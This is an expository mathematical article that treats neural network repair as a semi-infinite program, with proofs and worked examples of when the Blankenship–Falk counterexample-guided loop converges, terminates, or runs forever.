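# Exchange and cutting-plane methods from semi-infinite programming applied to neural network repair

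## Network repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints

Neural network repair means changing a trained network's weights so that it meets a safety requirement on every input in some region while still performing its original task. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the requirement imposes infinitely many conditions on a finite list of weights, and testing inputs one by one cannot show that they all hold. Mathematicians have studied such optimisation problems since the 1960s under the name semi-infinite programming. One of their standard methods repeatedly finds a condition that the current solution violates, adds it to the problem, and solves again. Researchers who repair networks use much the same procedure, which they call counterexample-guided repair. Theorems from semi-infinite programming can therefore be applied to repair when the network meets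 their assumptions.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feed-forward neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, and the layer sends an input z to f(Az + b). People often call both the matrix entries and the biases "weights", and θ will stand for the ones a repair may change. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

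Even tiny networks can be hard to interpret. Bollig gives an example with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A second network with the same structure but less tidy weights returns 3.049 on the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 on the inputs 4 and 9. It may also approximate the maximum, but a few nearly correct outputs do not show how large its error can be on other inputs.

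Asking that question precisely requires a property that a formula can express. A formula can easily require that a classifier's answer stay the same under small changes to a given picture, or that a controller's output stay below some limit, but nobody can write one that defines which pictures show a dog. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) defines a property as a set of inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, together with a set of allowed outputs. Its running example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that consists of 45 small networks. Five inputs describe the relative position and the speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories, of which the system picks the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 whenever the other aircraft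 is distant and much slower.

A violation function v(θ, x) turns such a property into a number. It is positive when the network with weights θ breaks the property at input x, and zero or negative otherwise. For the ACAS Xu property, v is the "clear of conflict" score minus 1500. If a property joins several inequalities with "and", v is the largest of their separate violations; if it joins them with "or", v is the smallest. (Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use a satisfaction function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

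An input in the region with v above zero is a counterexample. Verification is the task of finding one or proving that none exists. Verification tools are now established enough to have an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Finding a counterexample shows that the network is unsafe but does not fix it, so the network still needs repair.

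### The repair problem

Let X be the region of inputs. The repair problem is then:

minimise J(θ) subject to v(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) puts repair in this form, with the opposite sign for v. The function J measures how much the repair degrades the network. Without J, the problem would often be too easy, since a network that gives the same harmless output everywhere may well be safe.

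One usual choice of J is the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, measured it by either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. They reasoned that a small change to the weights is less likely to disturb behaviour that was already acceptable, but their experiments show that even the smallest change that achieves its aim can reduce accuracy substantially. For each of 100 images, they looked for the smallest change to the output layer of a digit classifier with 97% accuracy that would alter its answer on that image. When they minimised the largest change, accuracy fell to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum, it averaged 94%, but in the worst case it was 56%. These changes were attempts to remove a hidden ownership mark rather than safety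 repairs, but the same difficulty applies to repair because distance in weights is only a proxy for what the user cares about.

The other usual choice is the training loss, the error that the developers minimised when they first trained the network. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues resume training with this loss and add a penalty for each counterexample that the network still gets wrong. The training loss tracks performance more directly than squared distance does, but it requires the original data or a substitute. It is also a complicated function of the weights, whereas squared distance is a simple one with a single minimum.

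Whichever J one picks, most of the difficulty sits in the words "for every x". To check a single candidate θ, one has to know the worst violation

V(θ) = the maximum of v(θ, x) over all x in X,

and the network is safe exactly when V(θ) ≤ 0. Infinitely many constraints have become one constraint, but evaluating it means solving an optimisation problem over the inputs. As NEOS Guide's *Semi Infinite Programming* points out, this has to be a global optimisation. A search that climbs to a nearby peak of v and finds it below zero has proved nothing, since a higher peak may stand somewhere else in the region. For ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, deciding whether a counterexample exists is already NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

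Repair adds a second search around this one, asking whether some θ makes the property hold for all x. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces much of the extra difficulty to multiplication. A ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear in its input, but when the weights are also unknown, each neuron multiplies one unknown by another. Wurm therefore places repair in the second level of the "real hierarchy", a series of complexity classes for problems about polynomials over the real numbers. This classification describes the worst case, and particular repairs may be much easier.

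Network repair can be written as a semi-infinite program, an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. López and Still (2005), in *Semi-Infinite Programming*, trace the field's origins to Chebyshev approximation, which seeks a simple function, such as a polynomial, whose largest error over an interval is as small as possible. The variables are the polynomial's coefficients and an error bound, and each point of the interval adds the constraint that the error there must not exceed the bound. Charnes, Cooper and Kortanek coined the term in 1962, and Gustafson and Kortanek proposed the first numerical methods for models from applications in the early 1970s. Boetius and colleagues approached repair as robust optimisation, which often leads to the same kind of problem because it seeks a design that works for every value of some uncertain data. In repair,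 the uncertain data is the network's input.

### A network with one weight to repair

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the definitions concrete. Its input is a number x in [0, 1]. The first layer produces ReLU(x) and u = ReLU(θ), so θ is the bias of a neuron that has weight zero on the input. The second layer produces ReLU(x − u), ReLU(u − x) and ReLU(u). At most one of the first two is above zero, and their sum is |x − u|. The output layer takes half of ReLU(u), subtracts that sum and subtracts a further 0.1:

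y = u/2 − |x − u| − 0.1.

The property is y ≤ 0 for every x in [0, 1], so v(θ, x) = y. Only θ may change. It starts at 1 and must stay within [−1, 1.5], and the objective to minimise is J(θ) = (θ − 1)².

At θ = 1 the output is x − 0.6. Every input above 0.6 is therefore a counterexample, and the worst is x = 1, with a violation of 0.4. For any other θ in [0, 1] we have u = θ, and x appears only in the term −|x − θ|. That term is largest, namely zero, at x = θ, which lies inside the region. The worst violation is then

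V(θ) = θ/2 − 0.1,

and this is at most zero exactly when θ ≤ 0.2.

The rest of the allowed range contains no better repair. If θ is negative, u is zero and the output is −x − 0.1, so the network is safe, but θ is further from 1 than necessary. If θ lies between 1 and 1.5, the worst input is x = 1 and V(θ) = 0.9 − θ/2, which is at least 0.15, so the network is still unsafe. The best repair is therefore θ = 0.2, with an objective value of 0.64.

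Four terms from the theory of semi-infinite programming will matter repeatedly, and this network illustrates each of them.

- A function is *continuous* if sufficiently small changes in its arguments change its value by as little as one likes. Here v is continuous in θ and x together, because sums, products and ReLU are all continuous.
- A set of vectors is *compact* if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. The intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 1.5] are compact; the whole real line is not.
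- A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. As a function of θ, v is not convex. At the input x = 0.5 it equals −0.6 for θ = 0 and −0.1 for θ = 1, but 0.15 halfway between them. The constraint at that one input rules out the weights between 0.4 and 0.8 and allows those on either side.
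- A function is *Lipschitz* if some constant L exists such that moving the argument by a distance d never changes the value by more than L·d. For this network L = 1 works when x moves and L = 1.5 when θ moves.

### The two-step loop

No computer can hand infinitely many constraints to an optimiser one by one. The way round this is to keep a finite set S of inputs, enforce the property only there, and let S grow:

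```
S ← a finite set of inputs from X, possibly empty
repeat
    weight update:
        θ ← a minimiser of J(θ) subject to v(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in S
    counterexample search:
        x* ← a maximiser of v(θ, x) over all x in X
    if v(θ, x*) ≤ 0, stop and return θ
    add x* to S
```

*Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) presents this loop as the Blankenship–Falk algorithm, named after the two researchers who published it in the 1970s. The paper's version finds global optima in both steps and assumes continuous functions and compact sets, but not convexity.

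Goldberger and colleagues wrote down a very similar loop for networks. S begins with a counterexample that a verifier has already found. In each round their procedure goes back to the original network, finds the smallest change that corrects its behaviour on all of S at once, and verifies the result. The main difference lies in the search, since their loop accepts whatever counterexample the verifier returns and does not ask for the worst one. Boetius and colleagues later stated the loop for a general J and did ask for the worst input, though they let the weight update settle for a local minimum. The two fields have different names for the same parts:

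| Part of the loop | Semi-infinite programming | Counterexample-guided repair |
|---|---|---|
| θ | decision variables | network parameters |
| x | index of a constraint | network input |
| S | discretisation | counterexamples found so far |
| Weight update | master or lower-bounding problem | counterexample removal |
| Counterexample search | separation or lower-level problem | verification |

If the weight update finds a global minimum and the loop stops, the repaired network is optimal as well as safe. The inputs in S supply only some of the constraints, so the minimum objective value subject to them cannot be higher than the minimum subject to all of them. If the minimiser also satisfies the remaining constraints, no safe network has a lower objective value. Boetius and colleagues prove a version of this result that also covers local minima.

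All of that depends on the loop stopping. Goldberger and colleagues tried theirs on an ACAS Xu network, changing only its last layer, and gave up after several days, while the verifier was still working on the third modification. They suggested that the difficulty may have arisen because the counterexamples found so far were fairly far apart. A single unfinished run cannot show whether the loop would have stopped after one more round or continued forever.

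### Three senses of success

The strongest result one can hope for is *exact termination*, where the loop stops after finitely many updates with no violation left. In the example, this means stopping at some θ ≤ 0.2. Boetius and colleagues asked whether counterexample-guided repair always achieves this, but left the question open for neural networks with bounded input regions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites their work when it observes that repair by fine-tuning, meaning further training, forfeits guarantees of termination. The paper's own method provably terminates. It applies to controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, and it repairs them by picking new actions from a finite list. An ordinary ReLU network has real-valued weights and offers no such list.

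*Termination within a tolerance* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the loop stop after finitely many updates with a worst violation of at most a chosen ε > 0. With ε = 0.01, the loop in the example could stop at θ = 0.22, where V(θ) is exactly 0.01. The resulting network still has counterexamples, but it meets the slightly looser property y ≤ 0.01 on the whole region. Turan and colleagues state the Blankenship–Falk algorithm with this kind of tolerance in its stopping test.

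*Convergence in the limit* is weaker still, because the weights approach a solution but the loop may never stop. For example, the sequence 0.3, 0.25, 0.225, ..., which halves its distance to 0.2 at each step, converges to the best repair, but every network in it is unsafe. The classical theorem for the Blankenship–Falk algorithm guarantees only this kind of convergence. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) gives a version in which either the algorithm stops at an optimal solution or every accumulation point of its iterates is optimal. Turan and colleagues note that the algorithm may not produce a feasible point (here, a safe network) in finitely many steps.

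*Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee for convex problems. Its algorithms stop after finitely many iterations at a point that satisfies every constraint and whose cost is as close to optimal as the user wants. This counts as exact termination because only the cost J is approximate. Tolerating small constraint violations instead would leave the network slightly unsafe.

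The distinction matters in practice even for verifiers, which work in finite-precision arithmetic. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted only a loosened version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise another tool's proof.

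## Running the Blankenship–Falk loop and reading its convergence theorem

We can run the loop by hand on the network with one repairable bias. The bias θ starts at 1, and the network is safe exactly when θ ≤ 0.2. The set S starts empty, so the first weight update has no constraints and returns θ = 1, where J is zero. The search then finds the worst input, x = 1, with a violation of 0.4, and the loop adds that input to S.

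The second update must satisfy v(θ, 1) ≤ 0. For θ between 0 and 1 this constraint reads 1.5θ − 1.1 ≤ 0, so θ can be at most 0.7333. Weights between 1 and 1.5 all violate it. The closest allowed weight to 1 is therefore 0.7333, and the worst input for that weight is x = 0.7333, with a violation of 0.2667. The next few updates go the same way:

| Update | θ | J(θ) | Worst input | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
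| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7333 | 0.0711 | 0.7333 | 0.2667 |
| 3 | 0.5556 | 0.1975 | 0.5556 | 0.1778 |
| 4 | 0.4370 | 0.3169 | 0.4370 | 0.1185 |
| 5 | 0.3580 | 0.4121 | 0.3580 | 0.0790 |
| Best repair | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0 |

To see that this pattern continues, take a weight θₖ above 0.2 and at most 1. Its worst input is the same number, x = θₖ. The constraint at that input rules out all weights between 0.2 + (2/3)(θₖ − 0.2) and 2θₖ − 0.2, and the earlier counterexamples already rule out everything from there up to 1.5. The best weight still available is the lower end of the excluded interval:

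θₖ₊₁ = 0.2 + (2/3)(θₖ − 0.2).

Each update removes a third of the remaining distance to 0.2 and a third of the worst violation. After k further updates, the worst violation is 0.4 · (2/3)ᵏ. It falls tenfold about every six updates but never reaches zero.

Choosing better counterexamples would not help, because every finite version of this problem has an unsafe solution. An input at or below 0.2 rules out no weights, and an input x above 0.2 rules out an interval that starts at 0.2 + (2/3)(x − 0.2), which is above 0.2. So for any finite set of inputs S, weights just above 0.2 satisfy all the constraints. These weights are also closer to 1 than 0.2 is, so they score better in the weight update than the best repair, 0.2.

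### The theorem and its hypotheses

Blankenship and Falk proved in 1976 that the loop nevertheless approaches an optimal repair. In the language of network repair, their theorem has these hypotheses:

- The set Θ of allowed weights and the region X of inputs are both compact.
- J is continuous on Θ, and v is continuous in θ and x together.
- Θ contains at least one safe network.
- Every weight update returns a global minimiser of J subject to the constraints in S.
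- Every counterexample search is exact, so it returns an input with the worst violation.
- The loop never removes an input from S.

If all of these hold, the loop may stop after finitely many updates, in which case its final weights are an optimal repair. If it runs forever, the worst violation tends to zero, the objective value rises towards the optimal value, and every accumulation point of the weights is an optimal repair. An accumulation point is the limit of some subsequence. The weights can have two accumulation points if, for example, they keep jumping between the neighbourhoods of two equally good repairs.

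Any network with a continuous activation function meets the continuity condition for the same reason as the example, and v stays continuous when a property joins several inequalities with "and" or "or". J is also continuous when it is the squared distance from the original weights. The remaining hypotheses, which concern the choice of Θ and X and the quality of the two solvers, are harder to meet.

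### The proof

*A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2019) gives a complete proof that also allows a somewhat inexact search. With an exact search, the proof is as follows.

Let θₖ be the weights after the k-th update, xₖ the worst input the search then finds, and J\* the lowest objective value of any safe network in Θ.

Both steps of the loop have a solution because a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains a minimum and a maximum. The weight update minimises over the subset of Θ that satisfies finitely many constraints v(θ, x) ≤ 0. This subset is compact, and it is non-empty because it contains every safe network. The search maximises over X, which is also compact.

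If the loop stops, the final weights are safe and they minimise J over a set that includes all safe networks, so they are optimal. Suppose instead that it never stops. Then v(θₖ, xₖ) is positive for every k. The loop keeps xₖ in S, so all later weights satisfy the constraint there:

v(θⱼ, xₖ) ≤ 0 for every j > k.

Since Θ is compact, some subsequence of the weights converges to a point θ̄ in Θ. Far enough along this subsequence, θₖ and the next member θⱼ are as close together as one likes. The function v is continuous on a compact set and therefore uniformly continuous, so a sufficiently small change in θ changes v only slightly at all inputs at once. This uniformity is needed because the input xₖ changes from one update to the next. It follows that v(θₖ, xₖ) and v(θⱼ, xₖ) are almost equal. Since v(θₖ, xₖ) > 0 and v(θⱼ, xₖ) ≤ 0, v(θₖ, xₖ) must be close to zero. Because the search is exact,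 v(θₖ, xₖ) is the worst violation V(θₖ), so V(θₖ) tends to zero along the subsequence.

The limit θ̄ is then safe. For every input x in X, v(θₖ, x) ≤ V(θₖ), so letting k grow along the subsequence gives v(θ̄, x) ≤ 0 by continuity.

The accumulation point θ̄ is also optimal. Every safe network satisfies the constraints in S, so a global minimum subject to those constraints cannot exceed J\*. Hence J(θₖ) ≤ J\* at every update, and by continuity J(θ̄) ≤ J\*. Since θ̄ is safe, we also have J(θ̄) ≥ J\*. Therefore J(θ̄) = J\*, which proves the claim for every accumulation point.

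The whole sequence J(θₖ) converges to J\*, because it never decreases as S grows and a subsequence of it tends to J\*. V(θₖ) also tends to zero. If it did not, infinitely many of its values would stay above some positive number. But the corresponding weights would have a convergent subsequence, and by the argument above, the violations along it would tend to zero, which is a contradiction. When there is only one best repair, as in the example, the weights converge to it.

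The example also illustrates the central step of the convergence argument. When θ moves, v changes by at most 1.5 times as much. At x = 1, θ = 1 violates the constraint by 0.4, and the next iterate, θ = 0.7333, satisfies it with equality. Removing that violation requires a move of at least 0.4/1.5 = 0.2667, which is the distance between the two iterates. A large violation therefore keeps all later weights well away from the current ones, and a bounded set cannot contain infinitely many points separated by at least a fixed distance.

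### What each hypothesis contributes

The proof does not use convexity, which is a condition on the points between two others. It compares v only at weights that the loop has produced and at their limit. Blankenship and Falk assumed convexity for a variant that discards old constraints, but not for the loop that keeps them all. *Recent Advances in Nonconvex Semi-infinite Programming* (2021) surveys about two decades of later algorithms that also make no convexity assumptions.

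Convexity still matters in practice because the theorem assumes that each weight update finds a global minimum. Solvers can usually find one when J and the constraints are convex in θ. For a general network, they may get stuck at a local minimum or fail to find any weights that satisfy the constraints.

The proof uses the global minimum only to show that the limit is optimal. Showing that the limit is safe requires only that each update return weights satisfying every constraint collected so far, whatever the value of J. Seidel and Küfer (2019) separate the two conclusions in this way in *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems*. They study a modified loop whose updates return only stationary points, which satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solutions. They first prove that a limit of these points satisfies all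 the constraints, then remark that the same proof works for Blankenship and Falk's original algorithm. This is useful for repair by gradient-based training, which seldom guarantees a global minimum and so may converge to a safe network with a higher J than necessary.

The proof relies on exact search at only one step, which requires the violation found to equal the worst one. Some loss of accuracy is harmless, though Harwood and colleagues show that accepting an arbitrary counterexample can break convergence. Still's *Generalized Semi-Infinite Programming* proves a similar theorem for a method that adds several locally worst points in each round, provided that one of them is the global worst. This theorem again does not require convexity, and under further continuity conditions it lets the region X change with the decision variables. A repair tool can therefore add every counterexample its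 search finds, as long as the worst one is among them.

The proof used the compactness of Θ to get a convergent subsequence and the compactness of both sets to get uniform continuity. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* states the theorem under a milder condition on the variables, requiring only that the constraints in the initial S confine them to a compact set. Some such condition is necessary, since *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* shows that convergence can fail without bounds.

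If Θ contains no safe network, the loop cannot stop at one. It also cannot run forever, because the limit of an endless run would be a safe network in Θ. So after finitely many updates, no weights in Θ will satisfy all the constraints in S, and the weight update will have no solution. This proves that no change to the weights within Θ can repair the network.

An unfinished run still gives a lower bound on the cost of the best repair. Turan and colleagues describe the theorem in terms of these bounds, since J(θₖ) never exceeds that cost and converges to it. After five updates in the example, the loop has not found a safe network, but it has established that every safe network has a cost of at least 0.4121. The true minimum is 0.64.

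### Why the loop may never stop

The example network satisfies every hypothesis of the theorem, and its run converges, but no iteration produces a safe network. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence but not that the loop will stop at a safe network. A loop that accepts violations up to any fixed positive tolerance will stop, because the worst violation tends to zero.

One might suspect the non-convexity of v in θ, but Seidel and Küfer give an example in which the objective and all constraints are linear in the variables and the loop still runs forever. The problem is to minimise −p + 1.5q, with p and q between −1 and 1, subject to

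q ≥ 2tp − t² for every t in [−1, 1].

For each t, the constraint requires the point (p, q) to lie on or above the line tangent to the parabola q = p² at p = t. Together, the constraints require the point to lie on or above the parabola itself, and the best such point is (1/3, 1/9). With only finitely many values of t, the boundary is a chain of straight segments instead. From the third update on, the solution sits at a corner where two of the tangent lines meet, and its p-coordinate is the midpoint of the two corresponding values of t. The worst violation occurs at t = p, so the loop adds that midpoint and bisects again.

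When the loop starts from an empty set, p takes the values 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. These are all fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so p never equals the optimum, 1/3. The loop can stop only at the optimum, so it runs forever. In a way this differs from the network's failure, where no finite set of inputs gives the correct value. Here the single constraint at t = 1/3 would give the correct optimal value of −1/6, but bisection never produces that t.

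Even a loop that reaches the optimal value may take many iterations to do so. Turan and colleagues discuss a problem with one variable between 0 and 6 and an optimal value of 8. The loop's first lower bound is 4. The bound then rises slowly, through 4.19 and 4.38, and reaches 8 only on the 28th iteration, after the loop has collected 27 constraints. One well-chosen constraint would have been enough. Adding the most violated constraint, though natural, does not necessarily raise the lower bound by much.

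The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In 2019 Seidel and Küfer knew of no work on how fast the weights in Blankenship and Falk's loop converge. In their example the error roughly halves with each update, so reaching an accuracy of one in a million takes about 20 updates. For the network, each update multiplies the error by roughly 2/3.

### Exact termination for neural networks

Boetius and colleagues studied exact termination for repair and proved that a loop that stops has found an optimal repair (Proposition 4.1). The result requires neither continuity nor compactness. It also applies to local minima. If no nearby weights that satisfy the constraints in S have a lower objective value, then no nearby safe weights do.

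They then prove that the loop always stops for some simpler models. The first theorem assumes that v is linear in the input and that X is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. It covers linear regression, linear support vector machines (a type of classifier) and networks without non-linear activations. A linear function on such a region is largest at a corner, so the search always returns one of finitely many corners and eventually returns one already in S. The current weights satisfy the constraint there, so the worst violation is at most zero and the loop stops. The theorem allows any objective J for which the updates have solutions.

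Their second theorem extends this to single ReLU or sigmoid neurons (a sigmoid neuron's output varies smoothly between 0 and 1) with linear conditions on the output. As one input coordinate increases and the others stay fixed, such a neuron's output only rises or only falls. From any worst input in a box, one can therefore move each coordinate in turn to an end of its range without reducing the violation. The result is a corner that is also a worst input. If the search always picks a corner when several inputs are equally bad, the previous argument applies.

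This reasoning doesn't apply to networks with hidden layers. Boetius and colleagues point out that the worst input may lie anywhere inside the region and may move when the weights change. In the example network, the worst input is x = θ, in the interior of [0, 1], and every update moves it. Their summary table lists termination as proved for the two simple classes and as disproved for networks with unbounded input regions and for early-exit searches. It has a question mark for neural networks with bounded input regions. The counterexample for unbounded regions doesn't settle that case, because its inputs diverge to infinity, which is impossible in a bounded region. Bounded regions are the usual case in practice, and they include the ACAS Xu properties and the requirement that a classifier's answer stay the same under small changes to an image.

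The loop never stops on the example network, even though the input region is bounded, but this does not answer their question. The example repairs one bias and holds everything else fixed, whereas the question concerns the joint repair of all the weights. If the output layer's bias could move as well, lowering it from −0.1 to −0.5 would make the network safe with θ still at 1, at a squared distance of 0.16 instead of 0.64. The loop would then follow a different path, which the calculation above does not describe. The example does show that compactness, continuity and two perfect solvers do not by themselves guarantee exact termination. A proof of exact termination for joint repair would have to use some further property of networks or of J.

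In practice, the loop often stops. Boetius and colleagues observe this even for early-exit searches and leave explaining it to future work.

### Work since 2023

The question appears still open at the end of 2026. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) adapted the loop to agents that learn by trial and error. They repeat that the loop yields a safe agent if it terminates, but that it may not terminate. Here a counterexample is a starting state from which the agent eventually reaches an unsafe state. Checking this by simulation takes a lot of computation, so they propose training a second model, the safety critic, to predict whether a starting state is a counterexample, and repairing the critic along with the agent.

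They also describe how the step that removes counterexamples could itself run forever. If the updated critic no longer identifies the original agent's behavior as unsafe, the agent can return to its original weights and restart the cycle. To prevent this, they keep the earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training constraints. The classical proof also relies on keeping earlier constraints, because it uses the fact that later weights satisfy all of them.

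Several positive results rely on something being finite, such as the list of actions in the repair method of Kresse and colleagues. A similar argument works for weights on a finite grid. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current weights, so after finitely many updates the loop either stops or runs out of candidates. This covers every network on a computer, since a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values, but a network with thousands of weights has far too many combinations for the bound to be useful. The argument also assumes that the update finds the best point on the grid exactly.

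Wurm places repair with continuous weights in the real hierarchy, and repair with weights on a finite grid in the second level of the ordinary polynomial hierarchy, which starts with P and NP. Wurm observes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, and argues that developers should state which of the two problems their tool solves.

The closest result for continuous weights and inputs is for a related task. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) presents a method for finding contraction metrics, which are ways of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a dynamical system draw closer together. A learner proposes a metric, and a verifier checks the required inequality at N grid points. The inequality must hold at each point with enough slack to cover the gaps in the grid, based on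 a bound on how fast it can change between points. The learner must meet this stricter requirement at all the points collected so far, so every rejection adds a new grid point. After at most N rejections, the loop ends with a metric that is valid on the whole region.

This is exact termination, but it rests on strong assumptions. Some metric in the family must satisfy the stricter requirement everywhere, and the learner must always find parameters that satisfy it at the collected points. Preciado notes that the number of grid points can be enormous and that the theorem does not cover the gradient-based learner used in the experiments. Requiring slack would also change the answer in repair. The best repair in the example, θ = 0.2, has a worst violation of exactly zero, so requiring slack at every input would rule it out and lead to a network with a slightly worse objective value.

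## Keeping the weights and the inputs in bounded sets

The convergence theorem for the Blankenship–Falk loop assumes that the region X of inputs and the set Θ of allowed weights are both compact, meaning closed and bounded. The usual input regions are compact, but Θ may not be, because the definition of a network does not limit the size of its weights.

### Input regions

Most specifications use boxes of inputs. For example, a specification may require a classifier to give the same answer for every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some ε. Boetius and colleagues used ε = 0.03 when they repaired a digit classifier around groups of 25 images. Each group gives 25 boxes, and their union is compact because it is a finite union of compact sets.

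The repaired ACAS Xu property applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 away, one speed is at least 1,145 and the other is at most 60. It does not restrict the other two inputs. This region is unbounded as written, but each ACAS Xu network has a bounded input domain, and the part of the region inside that domain is compact. If a network has no such domain, the user has to choose limits, and the guarantee covers only inputs within them.

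A strict inequality, such as a speed below 60 rather than at most 60, leaves out part of the boundary. Since v is continuous at every input, if it is positive at a boundary point, it is also positive at nearby points of the region. Adding the boundary therefore cannot make a safe network unsafe.

### How unbounded inputs break the loop

Boetius and colleagues give a small fully connected network on which the loop runs forever. Its input x can be any real number, and θ is the bias of one hidden neuron. The hidden layer computes ReLU(θ) and ReLU(x + 2), and the outputs are

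y₁ = ReLU(2 − ReLU(θ)) and y₂ = ReLU(ReLU(θ) − ReLU(x + 2)).

The property is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, so v = 1 − y₁ − y₂. The objective J is y₁, which does not depend on x.

If θ is at least 2, then y₁ = 0 and J has its lowest possible value. But y₂ is also zero at every x ≥ θ − 2, so the worst violation is 1 and the network is unsafe. For θ between 0 and 2, J is 2 − θ and the worst violation is θ − 1. The best repair is therefore θ = 1, with J = 1.

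Suppose the loop starts at θ = 2 and the search returns x = 0. The constraint there allows θ ≤ 1 or θ ≥ 3, and the update picks a value from the second range because J is zero on it. If the update returns θ = 3, the search can return x = 1, which forces θ up to 4. This can continue indefinitely, because each new weight has a counterexample further out that forces a larger weight. The worst violation stays at 1 while θ moves further from the best repair.

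Both steps of the loop are exact here and all the functions are continuous, so only boundedness is missing. In this example, bounding either set is enough:

- With inputs limited to [−10, 10], the twelfth update returns θ = 13, which is safe on that region and has J = 0.
- With θ limited to [0, 10] instead, the tenth update finds no weight above 2 that satisfies the constraints, and it returns the best repair, θ = 1.

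Their formal result, Proposition 4.2, uses a less standard network with two parameters and outputs ReLU(θ₁θ₂) and ReLU(θ₁x + θ₂). If θ₁ stays at −1, θ₂ diverges to infinity in the same way. Other runs can terminate, because θ₁ = 0 with θ₂ ≥ 1 is safe and has J = 0, so the proposition shows only that termination is not guaranteed. Boetius and colleagues think a logic-based solver might well change one parameter and leave the other alone. Gradient-based training would get stuck earlier, because v is flat around the worst counterexamples and its gradient there is zero.

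Bounded weights do not always rescue the loop. Jungen, Djelassi and Mitsos show this in *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* with a problem that has one variable θ in [0, 2] and J = −θ. The input is a pair (a, b) of arbitrary real numbers, and

v = 1 − a²(b − θ)² if θ ≥ 1, and v = 3θ − 2 − a²(b − θ)² if θ < 1.

The best solution is θ = 2/3. For any θ ≥ 1 the worst violation is 1, and the search can find it at b = θ with any value of a. If the search returns a = 2, 4, 8 and so on, each constraint rules out only the weights within 1/a of the current one. The loop then produces θ = 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, ..., which converges to 1, where the worst violation is still 1. The classical proof relies on a large violation forcing a large step. Here v becomes steeper in θ as a grows, so smaller and smaller steps are enough to satisfy each new constraint.

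Jungen and colleagues prove that the loop converges if Θ is compact and the counterexamples stay bounded. They suggest choosing a large limit in advance and checking during the run that no counterexample exceeds it, although a short run that stays below a very high limit may be only weak evidence that the counterexamples are bounded. They also suggest that the search return the smallest input when several tie for worst. In their example, the smallest worst input is (0, 0). Its constraint rules out every θ above 2/3, so the next update returns the best solution. This doesn't help with the network of Boetius and colleagues, because the run above already used the smallest worst input each time.

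### How unbounded weights break it

In a second example from Jungen and colleagues, the inputs are bounded but one variable is not. The variables are p ≥ 0 and q in [0, 2], the input x lies in [0, 2], and

v = 1 − p(q − x)².

As a function of x, v is a peak of height 1 centred at q. No choice of p and q is safe, because v is always 1 at x = q. But v is positive only within 1/√p of q, so a large p makes the peak narrow enough to miss all the counterexamples found so far.

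The objective is −1 for every q ≥ 1 and −q otherwise, so all values of q above 1 are tied. Successive updates can return (p, q) = (4, 2), (16, 1.5), (64, 1.25) and so on, and the run never ends or shows that the problem has no solution. If p had an upper limit P, each counterexample would rule out every q within 1/√P of it. Finitely many counterexamples would then rule out all of [0, 2], and the update would report that no solution exists. Large weights can cause the same problem in an actual network, because they let the output change so steeply that good behaviour at the collected inputs implies little about the inputs between them.

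The theorem holds without full compactness of Θ. Jungen and colleagues consider only the weights that the loop may still have to rule out. These are the unsafe weights that satisfy the constraints in the initial S and have an objective value no higher than that of the best repair. If this smaller set is bounded and its boundary lies in Θ, the loop converges, given continuity conditions slightly weaker than the usual ones.

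This condition is hard to check in advance because the objective value of the best repair is unknown before the run. For compact X, the paper gives a simpler sufficient condition: some safe network exists, and J is *coercive*, meaning that J tends to infinity as the size of the weights does.

### The bound from a distance objective

Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ\* a best repair. The squared distance from θ₀, J(θ) = ‖θ − θ₀‖², is coercive.

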